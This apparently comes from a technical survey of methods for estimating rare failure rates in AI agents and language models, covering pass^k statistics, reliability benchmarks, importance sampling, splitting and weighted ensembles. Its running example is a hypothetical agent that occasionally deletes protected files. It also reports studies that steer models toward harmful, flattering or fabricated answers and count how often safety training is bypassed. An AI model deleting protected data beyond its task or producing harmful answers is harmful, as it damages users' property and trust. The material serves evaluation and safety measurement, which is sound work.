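Averaging over a suite removes most of this noise. With 500 tasks like this one, the standard deviation of the suite's pass^8 would be about 1.9 points. But averaging also hides rare failures in pass^8. In the earlier example, one task in 500 has a 1-in-100 chance of deleting protected files, and this would lower the suite's pass^8 by only about 0.015 points.

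After ten successful runs, a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives a probability of 11/19, or 58%, that the next eight runs all succeed, which seems a fairer summary than the 100% implied by the observed success rate. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of the success rate and credible intervals. Their method also handles graded outcomes, such as partly correct answers, and can use results from an older version of a model as its prior.

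With a uniform prior, their Bayesian method always ranks models in the same order as the plain average, so it adds only the interval. They tested 11 models on four mathematics competitions, up to 80 times per question, and measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking stopped changing. On one competition, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 runs on average and pass@k about 70. The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the reference was the Bayesian ranking after 80 runs. Because pass@k measures something else, it might correctly rank the models differently.

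Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when two credible intervals overlap. This rule is more cautious than the usual significance test, which requires the scores to differ by about 2 standard errors of the difference. Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors. The rule prevents many false winners but misses some real differences.

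### More attempts than the tester made

With n runs per task, the unbiased estimators work only when k is no larger than n. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the pattern of successes across the suite determines the averages of q, q², and so on up to q^n, but generally not the averages of higher powers, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

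If an agent runs each task in a very large suite once and solves half of them, it may succeed half the time on every task, or always on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its pass^2 is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. A second run of each task would distinguish the two cases, but single runs of new tasks would not.

Singh and Singh measured the gap using a public set of 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama models. They asked how precisely 16 answers per problem would determine pass@1,000 if the number of problems were unlimited. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail could still vary by a factor of 183 for the smaller model and 2,612 for the larger one. With 64 answers per problem, the range on the mathematics set shrank to about 3%. How fast the range shrinks depends on the mix of tasks, so there is no general rule for how many runs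 are enough.

Their result also applies to pass^k if successes and failures are swapped. When k is larger than n, pass^k lies between (pass^n)^(k/n) and pass^n. For example, DeepSWE-preview has a pass^5 of 15.5%, so without other data its pass^50 could be anywhere from nearly zero to 15.5%. Milletarì and Kundu cite separate work by Pahan Dewasurendra (2026) on the same bounds and on confidence intervals for pass@k.

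To get a single number, a tester has to assume something about how q varies between tasks. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, then extends it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the fitted points all come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, and that the true curve may not be a straight line. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead assume a distribution of success rates across tasks and fit it to the results from every task. Such forecasts can be accurate, but a tester can't confirm their assumptions from the runs.

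A single task is different because it has only one q, which determines pass^k for every k. The only difficulty is that a small error in the estimate of q becomes a large error in q^k.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, simulated tool faults and changed data formats. From all these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

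The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2q̂ − 1)², where q̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, an earlier formula overestimated the variance and gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Outside readers spotted the mistake.

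An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect corrected consistency score on it. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50% accuracy has 0.55. The score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent solves a task with probability q, its expected score from n runs is (2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/n. With five runs, a task that the agent solves half the time therefore scores 0.2 on average instead of zero. Princeton chose a formula that describes the observed runs rather than the agent's underlying success rate, so scores from five runs and from fifty aren't comparable.

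Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases and barely on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of this lag may come from how the scores are scaled. Most agents already score above 0.9 for coping with tool faults, so that component has little room to rise. A task's consistency score also falls before it rises as an agent improves, because it is 1 when the agent never solves the task and 0 when the agent solves it half the time. This could also help explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Their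 observation that agents often fail to repeat a success does not depend on how the scores are combined.

The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare, severe harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score well. Safety is therefore reported separately, with a hard constraint against any deterioration.

The separate safety score has the same weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with the most severe counting as 1. The agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs would score 0.99. A count of severe violations, with an upper bound on their rate, would be more informative. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if none contained a severe violation, the average rate could be as high as 2.3%.

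### What benchmarks disclose

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, besides relying on single runs, papers too rarely state how many runs they used. Several 2026 benchmarks disclose more. *T1-Bench*, which tests agents that call tools in conversation, reports both pass@k and pass^k. Chai and colleagues state the number of positions, the number of runs (three for each model and setting), and how they calculated their 95% intervals.

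Those intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the score. Chai and colleagues draw whole positions rather than individual games, because three games from one position are evidence about only that position. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, applies the same method to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and finds that the top two agents are statistically tied. The post weights each task equally because the number of runs per task varied widely.

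*CatchBench* (2026), which tests whether agent failures can be caught, is unusually open about the limits of its intervals. Its documentation warns that they understate how much results could change in a rerun, because a language model judged each run only once and the stored results don't include the temperature, the seed or which repeat they came from.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solved them in every run, in some or in none. To compare two set-ups, it counts the tasks that became consistently solved and the tasks that stopped being consistently solved, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. This can reveal a task that got worse while the average improved. However, "consistently solved" means little without the number of runs. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 73% chance of solving it in all of three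 runs and a 12% chance of solving it in all of twenty.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst result across the tested seeds and the average of the worst fifth, on the grounds that people get called in for the worst case, not the average one. But the worst result can never improve as the tester adds seeds, so a test with few seeds makes an agent look safer. A failure that happens in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in five runs.

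The bootstrap works for averages but not for failures that never appeared. If all 200 runs are clean, every resample is clean too, so the interval has zero width, as it does under the normal approximation. A benchmark that reports bootstrap intervals for its scores should still use an exact bound for rare failures.

### An adequate report

A report of a failure rate should give readers enough information to recalculate the bound and judge whether its assumptions hold. The table gives this information for the file-management agent, using illustrative settings. It also includes three extra runs whose sandbox did not start, to show how to report exclusions.

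| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One: tidy a project folder, starting from the same files, clock and environment seed |
| Failure | Any protected file missing when the run ends or times out |
| Agent | Exact model version, harness version and dates of the test |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, new model seed for each run, no stored responses |
| Runs per task | 200 |
| Failures | 0 |
| Interval | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.5% |
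| Stopping rule | 200 completed runs, chosen before the first |
| Excluded runs | 3 of the 203 started, because the sandbox did not start and the agent took no action |

Several of these entries could change the result. If the tester had wanted to be able to stop at any time, the confidence sequence described earlier would have given a bound of 4.1%. If the three excluded runs had counted as failures, the bound would have been 3.8%. Excluding them is reasonable because the agent had not acted. Excluding a run whose sandbox crashed halfway through would be harder to justify, since the agent's own commands might have caused the crash. The tester should write the rule for exclusions before the test and apply it without looking at the verdicts.

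A report on several tasks should give the number of runs and failures for each one. Singh and Singh also recommend separating direct estimates from forecasts. Ten runs per task allow a direct estimate of pass^10, but a report that gives a figure for pass^100 should state either the full range of possible values or the model that produced the figure.

The report can also convert the bound into the chance of completing the number of jobs a user plans to run without a failure. If the file-management agent's failure rate were at the upper bound of 1.5%, it would have a 22% chance of completing 100 jobs without deleting a protected file.

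## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting the results

Some failures are too rare to measure by running the agent and counting them. Showing that an agent deletes protected files less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million clean runs, and measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million. *Importance sampling* can estimate the rate with far fewer runs. The tester makes an altered copy of the model, called the *proposal model*, that fails much more often, runs it instead of the original, and corrects the results for the alteration. Engineers and financial analysts have long used the method, and researchers have recently adapted it to language models.

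### Weighting each failure

Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular run y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal produces it. The failure rate p is the sum of P(y) over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)], summing over all failing runs y

The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the *weight* of run y. The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's runs, in which a failing run counts as its weight and a clean run counts as zero. For example, a failure that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. To estimate the average, the tester runs the proposal N times, adds up the weights of the runs that failed, and divides by N.

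The earlier folder-clearing agent deletes a protected file either with a single command (probability 0.0002) or while deleting files one by one (about 0.0001). Suppose a proposal fails in each of these ways in a quarter of its runs. If we treat each way as a single possible run for simplicity, the weights are 0.0002/0.25 = 0.0008 and 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004. In 400 runs, the tester sees about 100 failures of each kind, which gives the correct estimate of (100 × 0.0008 + 100 × 0.0004)/400, or 3 in 10,000. The original agent has an 89% chance of completing 400 runs without a failure.

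The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every failing run that the original can.

### Why the environment drops out

An agent's run contains the environment's responses as well as the model's tokens, and the tester usually has no idea how probable a given response was. Fortunately, the weight doesn't depend on it. In a fixed environment, the actions so far determine each response, so the response has probability 1 under both models and contributes a factor of 1/1. A simulated customer's reply may have some unknown probability, but it is the same whichever model wrote the preceding conversation, so it cancels too. Only the model's own tokens remain:

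w(y) = product, over the tokens the model wrote, of (probability under the original) / (probability under the proposal)

To calculate the weight, the tester feeds the finished transcript to the original model and records the probability it assigns to each token the proposal generated. Tool outputs are part of the context for later tokens but contribute no factor to the weight.

The cancellation fails if the environment reacts to the change of model. For example, a proposal that runs more slowly than the original may exceed a time limit that the original would have met. Limiting the number of steps instead of the time avoids this.

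### How many runs it can save

Yang and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail and D is the *weight dispersion*, the variance of the weights among failing runs divided by the square of their mean. If the proposal makes every failing run more probable by the same factor, D is 0. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, D is 1. Dividing by p² and taking the square root gives the relative error:

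√[(1 − r + D) / (rN)]

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, half of the proposal's runs fail, D is 1, and the tester does 500 runs. The relative error is √(1.5/250), or about 8%. Plain sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(np), so it would need about 1.7 million runs to reach the same error.

The failure rate p does not appear in the formula for the relative error, so the same 500 runs would measure a rate of 1 in a billion just as precisely if the tester could build an equally good proposal. In plain sampling, the proposal is the original model, so D is 0 and r is p. An ideal proposal would always fail and would produce failing runs in the same proportions as the original model. Then r would be 1 and D would be 0, and a single run would give the exact answer, but the tester would have to know p to construct such a proposal. In practice, it is hard to make failures common without overrepresenting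 some of them much more than others.

### Random inputs to a deterministic model

An early paper on language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), addressed the different problem of estimating how often a randomly drawn input would make a model output a particular token. The models ran at temperature zero, so all the randomness was in the input, and any single fixed input would have had a failure rate of either 0 or 1.

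Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured those rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token likely, was more accurate than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating into its tail.

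The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, was more interested in methods that don't have to find a failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, so a search could miss catastrophic behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. Importance sampling fails in such a case because it has to find the failure, and it has the same weakness when the randomness is in the output.

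### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model's random answers to a fixed input would be harmful. They began with plain sampling. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training and drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. The requests used no tricks to get around the safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

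| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. But the share also grew steadily as the number of answers at temperature 1 increased. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers to more. The totals are also sensitive to the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests would receive at least one false flag.

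Angell and colleagues then tried to estimate the same rates from fewer answers. They built proposals by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction that makes harmful answers more common. A stronger shift produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the weights more variable. They therefore blended the proposal with the original model, or switched back to the original partway through an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

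The estimates generally agreed with the counts from 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on innocuous questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, 20 for each behaviour. It reduced the number of answers needed more for flattery, which was rarer, as the variance formula would predict.

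The agreement is weakest as evidence at the lowest rates. A single failure in 10,000 answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests whose count was zero, so the remaining counts at the lowest rates tend to be too high. For one request to Phi-4, their method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting. They found that rewording a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude. They also used the rates to forecast the risk from unseen requests.

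### Rates down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to build a proposal and some failures to tune it on, which are hard to obtain when the failure is very rare. Two other approaches avoid this requirement. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a long series of random edits to a finished text instead of training a proposal. It accepts or rejects each edit so that the texts drift towards the rare event, then reweights them. Yang and colleagues train a proposal by adjusting the model's weights (its learned parameters, not the weights given to runs). The training rewards a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a particular word, so it can begin before any failure has occurred.

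Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events with rates as low as 1 in a billion. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in the output. These events have little to do with safety, but their true rates can be measured precisely. At each step of an ordinary output, they recorded the probability that the token would come next, whether or not it did. About a million outputs were enough to measure even the rarest of these rates with a standard error of about 1%.

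The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small with 10-token outputs. For each method, it gives the number of outputs needed to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The last column is the computing time of plain sampling divided by that of the new method, including training.

| Event | True rate | Plain sampling | Trained proposal | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
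| "the", "was", "and", in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |
| One rare token (average of ten) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |

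For single tokens in the rarest of these ranges, the method was on average more than 800 times faster than plain sampling at every output length and accuracy plotted. With 50-token outputs, an estimate took about 37 minutes on one GPU, while plain sampling took over three weeks. The speedup was much smaller for combinations of words, especially when the words could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover all six possible orders. For the two most common events in the table, the method took more computing time than plain sampling because of the time spent on training.

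Training each proposal took 38,400 outputs, which is cheap when each output is ten tokens from GPT-2, but an agent's run costs much more. At the median of $3.26 per run quoted earlier for the short version of SWE-bench Verified, 38,400 runs would cost about $125,000. Training would also take more runs than the 29,956 without a failure needed to bound a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It would be worthwhile only for rarer failures, or for a tester who needs to measure the rate rather than bound it. In the worked case above, the 500 runs plus 38,400 for training would still be about 43 times fewer than 1.7 million.

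Yang and colleagues also ran the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* on five single-token events, giving it 1.38 times as much computing time as their own method. Its estimate was accurate for an event with a rate of 1 in 1,600 and about a third too low for one with a rate of 1 in 87,000, but it never produced any of the three rarer events. Their own method's estimates were within 36% of the true rate for all five. This was a small comparison by the developers of the competing method, but it shows that a search by local edits can fail to reach a rare event.

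### Failures that the proposal misses

The folder-clearing agent fails 3 times in 10,000 runs. Suppose a new proposal nearly always deletes files one by one and picks a protected file half the time. It hardly ever uses the single command and fails that way only once in 50,000 runs, compared with once in 5,000 for the original. In 500 runs, the tester has a 99% chance of never seeing a single-command failure. If none appears, the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate, with an apparent relative error of less than 5%.

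In the other 1% of tests, a single-command failure appears with a weight of 10. This one run raises the estimate to about 2%, nearly 70 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, but a tester who does the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

A comment on the LessWrong post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* uses insults to illustrate the same problem. An altered model may produce "numbskull" more and more often, while "buffoon" stays as rare as before. A tester who studies the altered model's insults would then overlook "buffoon".

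Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to write secure code and built the proposal by partly reversing the effect of that training. They compared reweighted estimates from 1,024 outputs with direct counts from far larger samples. The table gives five of their 12 results for short functions. "Coverage" is the share of failures in the direct count whose exact code also appeared among the proposal's failures.

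| Security weakness | Rate by direct count | Coverage | Estimate divided by direct count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption input | 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| Unsafe loading of data, earlier version | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| Unsafe loading of data, later version | 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| Weak encryption | 1 in 11,000 | 94% | 0.80 (0.50 to 1.33) |
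| Uncontrolled use of resources | 1 in 5,300 | 97% | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) |

The estimates were accurate when coverage was high. In the first row, the estimate was about 1/75 of the direct count, and its interval excluded the true rate by a wide margin. In the second row, one rare failure with a very large weight made the estimate far too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the coverage only because they had the direct counts, which someone who needs importance sampling doesn't have.

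The usual diagnostics don't help, because they use only the runs the proposal produced. The *effective sample size*, for instance, is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the actual ones. It falls when a few runs carry most of the weight. But in the folder example, all the failures the tester sees have the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues point out that the dispersion D can be arbitrarily large while this diagnostic shows no problem. Another check is whether the weights of all runs, including clean ones, average 1. Missing the single-command failures lowers the average only from 1 to 0.9998, which is too little to notice.

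Squared relative error, a standard measure of accuracy, can mislead researchers even when they know the true rate. It can never exceed 1 for an underestimate, but it can reach the thousands for a large overestimate. Yang and colleagues' worst estimates were for a token with a rate of about 1 in 10 billion. These estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet by average squared error, this token showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore judged their method by how many factors of ten separated each estimate from the true rate.

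### What a tester can still conclude

Importance sampling gives a guaranteed lower limit on the failure rate. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 times the true rate or more. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1 in 200,000. This limit holds only if the tester fixes the proposal before the final runs, but the proposal doesn't have to cover every failure.

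There is no comparable upper limit on the failure rate. A tester can combine the two methods by giving half of the 500 runs to the original model and calculating the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, so a missed failure can no longer produce an enormous overestimate. But only the 250 ordinary runs provide evidence about failures that the proposal never produces. If those runs are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is 1.2%. A tester who wants to claim that the overall failure rate is below some limit therefore still has to rely on counting clean runs.

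Comparing several proposals can reveal a missed failure if one of them finds it, but agreement between similar proposals is weak evidence that none was missed. For the first row of the table above, Reichherzer and colleagues made a second estimate using a proposal altered in the same direction by a different amount. The first estimate was 0.013 of the direct count and the second was 0.016, so they were close to each other but both far too low. Proposals altered in unrelated ways would be a better test.

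A failure that has already happened in use is more informative, if the developer has kept the transcript. The developer can calculate its weight without running anything. If that weight is thousands of times larger than the weights of failures sampled from the proposal, the proposal is missing that kind of failure and needs rebuilding.

### From short answers to agents

None of these experiments tested an agent that acts over many steps. Wu and Hilton left long outputs and interaction with the outside world to later work. Yang and colleagues had agents in mind but tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues used single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They also give a formula for conversations, in which the user's replies cancel as described above, but they did not test it. Reichherzer and colleagues used short pieces of code.

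Length is a problem because every token multiplies the weight by another factor. Yang and colleagues kept the proposal close to the original at each step, and needed 349 outputs at a length of 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,103 at 50. An agent's transcript can be thousands of tokens long. Suppose each token's factor typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others. The dispersion D over L tokens is then about e^(L/100) − 1, which is 0.65 for 50 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000. If half the proposal's runs fail, a relative error of 8% would take about 7 million runs at 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling needs 1.7 million runs for the same error when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

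A tester can limit this by altering the model only at the steps that matter, since any token to which the two models give the same probability contributes a factor of 1. For the file-management agent, this might be the step at which it chooses how to delete the files. But the tester must then know where the failure begins, and a proposal altered at one step can miss failures that begin at another. Choosing what to reward when training a proposal involves the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding something that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command at all. A condition that is too broad wastes many runs on harmless deletions, but one that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal misses failures and the tester can't see the error.

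The method also requires more access than plain sampling. The tester needs the probability that the original model assigns to every token in a text another model wrote. To build a proposal with Angell and colleagues' method or Yang and colleagues', the tester also needs the model's parameters. A developer has this access to its own models, and anyone has it to an open model, but a company that uses an agent through a provider's interface usually doesn't. It would have to rely on the developer's estimate, and should ask how the developer built the proposal and what failures it found.

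Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) object to the extra learning that a proposal usually requires. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, they sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on partly finished outputs that look likely to end in the rare event.

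## Branching from partly finished runs

Statisticians call the general approach behind Liu and colleagues' method *splitting*. The tester pauses runs partway through, makes more copies of the ones that look closer to failure, and continues the copies. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The tester doesn't need to know the probability of any token, because every token comes from the model being tested.

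### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the file-management agent can delete a protected file only by passing through three earlier stages. It decides to delete files in bulk, then chooses a folder that contains a protected file, then skips the list of protected files. The deletion itself is the fourth stage. Let p₁ be the probability that a run reaches the first stage, p₂ the probability that a run at the first stage goes on to the second, and so on. No run can reach a stage without the ones before it, so

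p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four factors is 1 in 10, p is 1 in 10,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than 1 in 10. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. The tester saves a snapshot of each one and starts a total of 1,000 continuations from these snapshots, of which about 100 reach the second stage. After two more rounds, the tester multiplies the four observed shares to estimate p.

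With n continuations, the squared relative error of one stage is (1 − p₁)/(np₁), which here is 0.9/100, or 0.009. For a product of independent estimates, these squared errors roughly add. The total is 0.036, so the relative error is about 19%. Plain sampling with 4,000 runs would have a relative error of about 158% and a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes nine such stages, so 9,000 continuations would give a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that error.

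These figures are a best case, because they assume that all runs at a given stage are equally likely to go further. Copies of one snapshot share everything that happened before it, so if the agent misread the list of protected files early in the run, every copy contains the same mistake. With ten copies per snapshot and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 continuations give as much information as about 526 independent ones, and the error in the four-stage example rises from 19% to about 25%.

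### Restarting an agent halfway

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to simulated networks, saves all the simulator state needed to restart a run whenever it reaches a new level. For an agent, that state includes the transcript, the files, any running programs, the clock and the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. In the scripted experiment described earlier, the restored copies diverged from the original runs because that position was left out. The model's own random draws must be new in every copy, as they must be in separate runs.

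A tester can take a snapshot of a sandbox, but not of an outside service. If the agent has already sent an email or changed a record in someone else's database, every copy of the run starts with that action done. The easiest place to branch is between tool calls, when no command is running and the tester can send the transcript back to the model. This may be too coarse if the agent decides to delete everything and forgets the protected files within a single command. The tester then has to branch in the middle of the model's response.

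### Telling which runs are closer to failure

The tester also needs a score for unfinished runs. *SCARCE* (2026), which uses splitting to estimate how often attacks get past a model's safety training, describes expert design of the intermediate stages as the bottleneck of the classical method. *Adaptive* splitting sets the stages automatically, for example by continuing the top tenth of runs in each round. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also sets its stages this way. Adaptive splitting still needs a score to rank the runs.

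The ideal score for an unfinished run is the probability that it will fail. Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of the run this probability is p itself, so anyone who could calculate the score would already know p. Learning the score from examples is also hard, because ordinary runs fail only about once per 1/p attempts.

Existing predictors of agent failure are worse at telling which runs of a task will fail than their published scores suggest. Their reported AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a worse score than a successful one, is often between 0.85 and 0.94. Random guessing would score 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that such figures mostly reflect differences between tasks. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached 0.945. When they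 compared only runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that used the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

Most of those failures were ordinary unsuccessful attempts, which can go wrong in many ways. A deletion has more obvious warning signs, such as a delete command aimed at the wrong folder, so a hand-made score might do better. But the score may cover only the kinds of failure its designer thought of.

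The folder-clearing agent fails in about 3 of every 10,000 runs, twice through a single bulk command and once while deleting files one by one. Suppose the tester starts 1,000 runs and branches when the agent chooses the bulk command. About 10 runs reach that point, and 100 continuations of each produce about 20 failures. Each of these failures counts as a hundredth of a run, so together they add 2 in 10,000 to the estimate. The other 990 runs continue without branching, and there is a 91% chance that none of them fails, which leaves the estimate a third too low. If one of them fails, it counts as a whole run, and the estimate jumps to 12 in 10,000, four times the true rate.

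Importance sampling had the same weakness, but its overestimate in the earlier example was nearly 70 times the true rate. The error is smaller here because no run counts for more than it would in a plain sample of 1,000.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues use *weighted ensemble sampling*, a version of splitting from molecular simulation. It keeps the number of unfinished outputs constant. The outputs start with equal weights, and at regular checkpoints the method sorts them into groups and gives each group the same number of places.

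Suppose there are 100 outputs with a weight of 0.01 each, and at a checkpoint 98 look ordinary and 2 look promising. Each group gets 50 places. The 2 promising outputs become 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. Random draws reduce the 98 ordinary outputs to 50, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. Each group's total weight stays the same. When all the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of those that failed.

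Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method groups the outputs, though bad groups make it less precise. With N outputs in M equal groups, no weight can exceed M/N, no matter how long the outputs are. For agents, this is a real advantage over importance sampling, which multiplies the weight by another factor at every token.

Their main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as highly toxic, which happened about once in 80,000 stories. They made 40 estimates with each grouping method, using 14,336 stories per estimate. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many stories for the same precision.

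| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation, per 100,000 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.1 | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal state at the latest token, then by toxicity | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.01 |
| By the model's average internal state, then by toxicity | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.16 |

Toxicity alone was a poor guide because the opening words of a story rarely contain anything toxic, so stories with very different chances of becoming toxic got similar scores. The model's internal activations contained some information about how the story would continue.

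Even the best of these results is only a modest improvement. Its standard deviation is 1.6 times the true rate, compared with 2.4 for plain sampling, and Liu and colleagues selected it from a larger set of configurations. They also report how close each average came to the true rate, in some cases within 1%. But they measured that rate from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it has a standard error of about 28%. The two methods with a learned proposal did worse. By the same formula, their efficiencies are about 0.5 and 0.6, so neither beat plain sampling on this event.

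Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per estimate. For two of the requests, the rate was 3% to 4%, and plain sampling with the same number of answers would have been about as precise or better. For a third, the rate was 1 in 400, and the estimates had less than half the spread of plain sampling, although this comes from only five repetitions.

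Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the tester changes the definition of failure after the test. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about six or seven times as common, and reused their existing samples. The proposal-based estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the original event. The weighted ensembles that used internal signals were within about 2% on average. A tester could therefore reuse the runs from such an ensemble after deciding that overwriting a protected file should also count as a failure.

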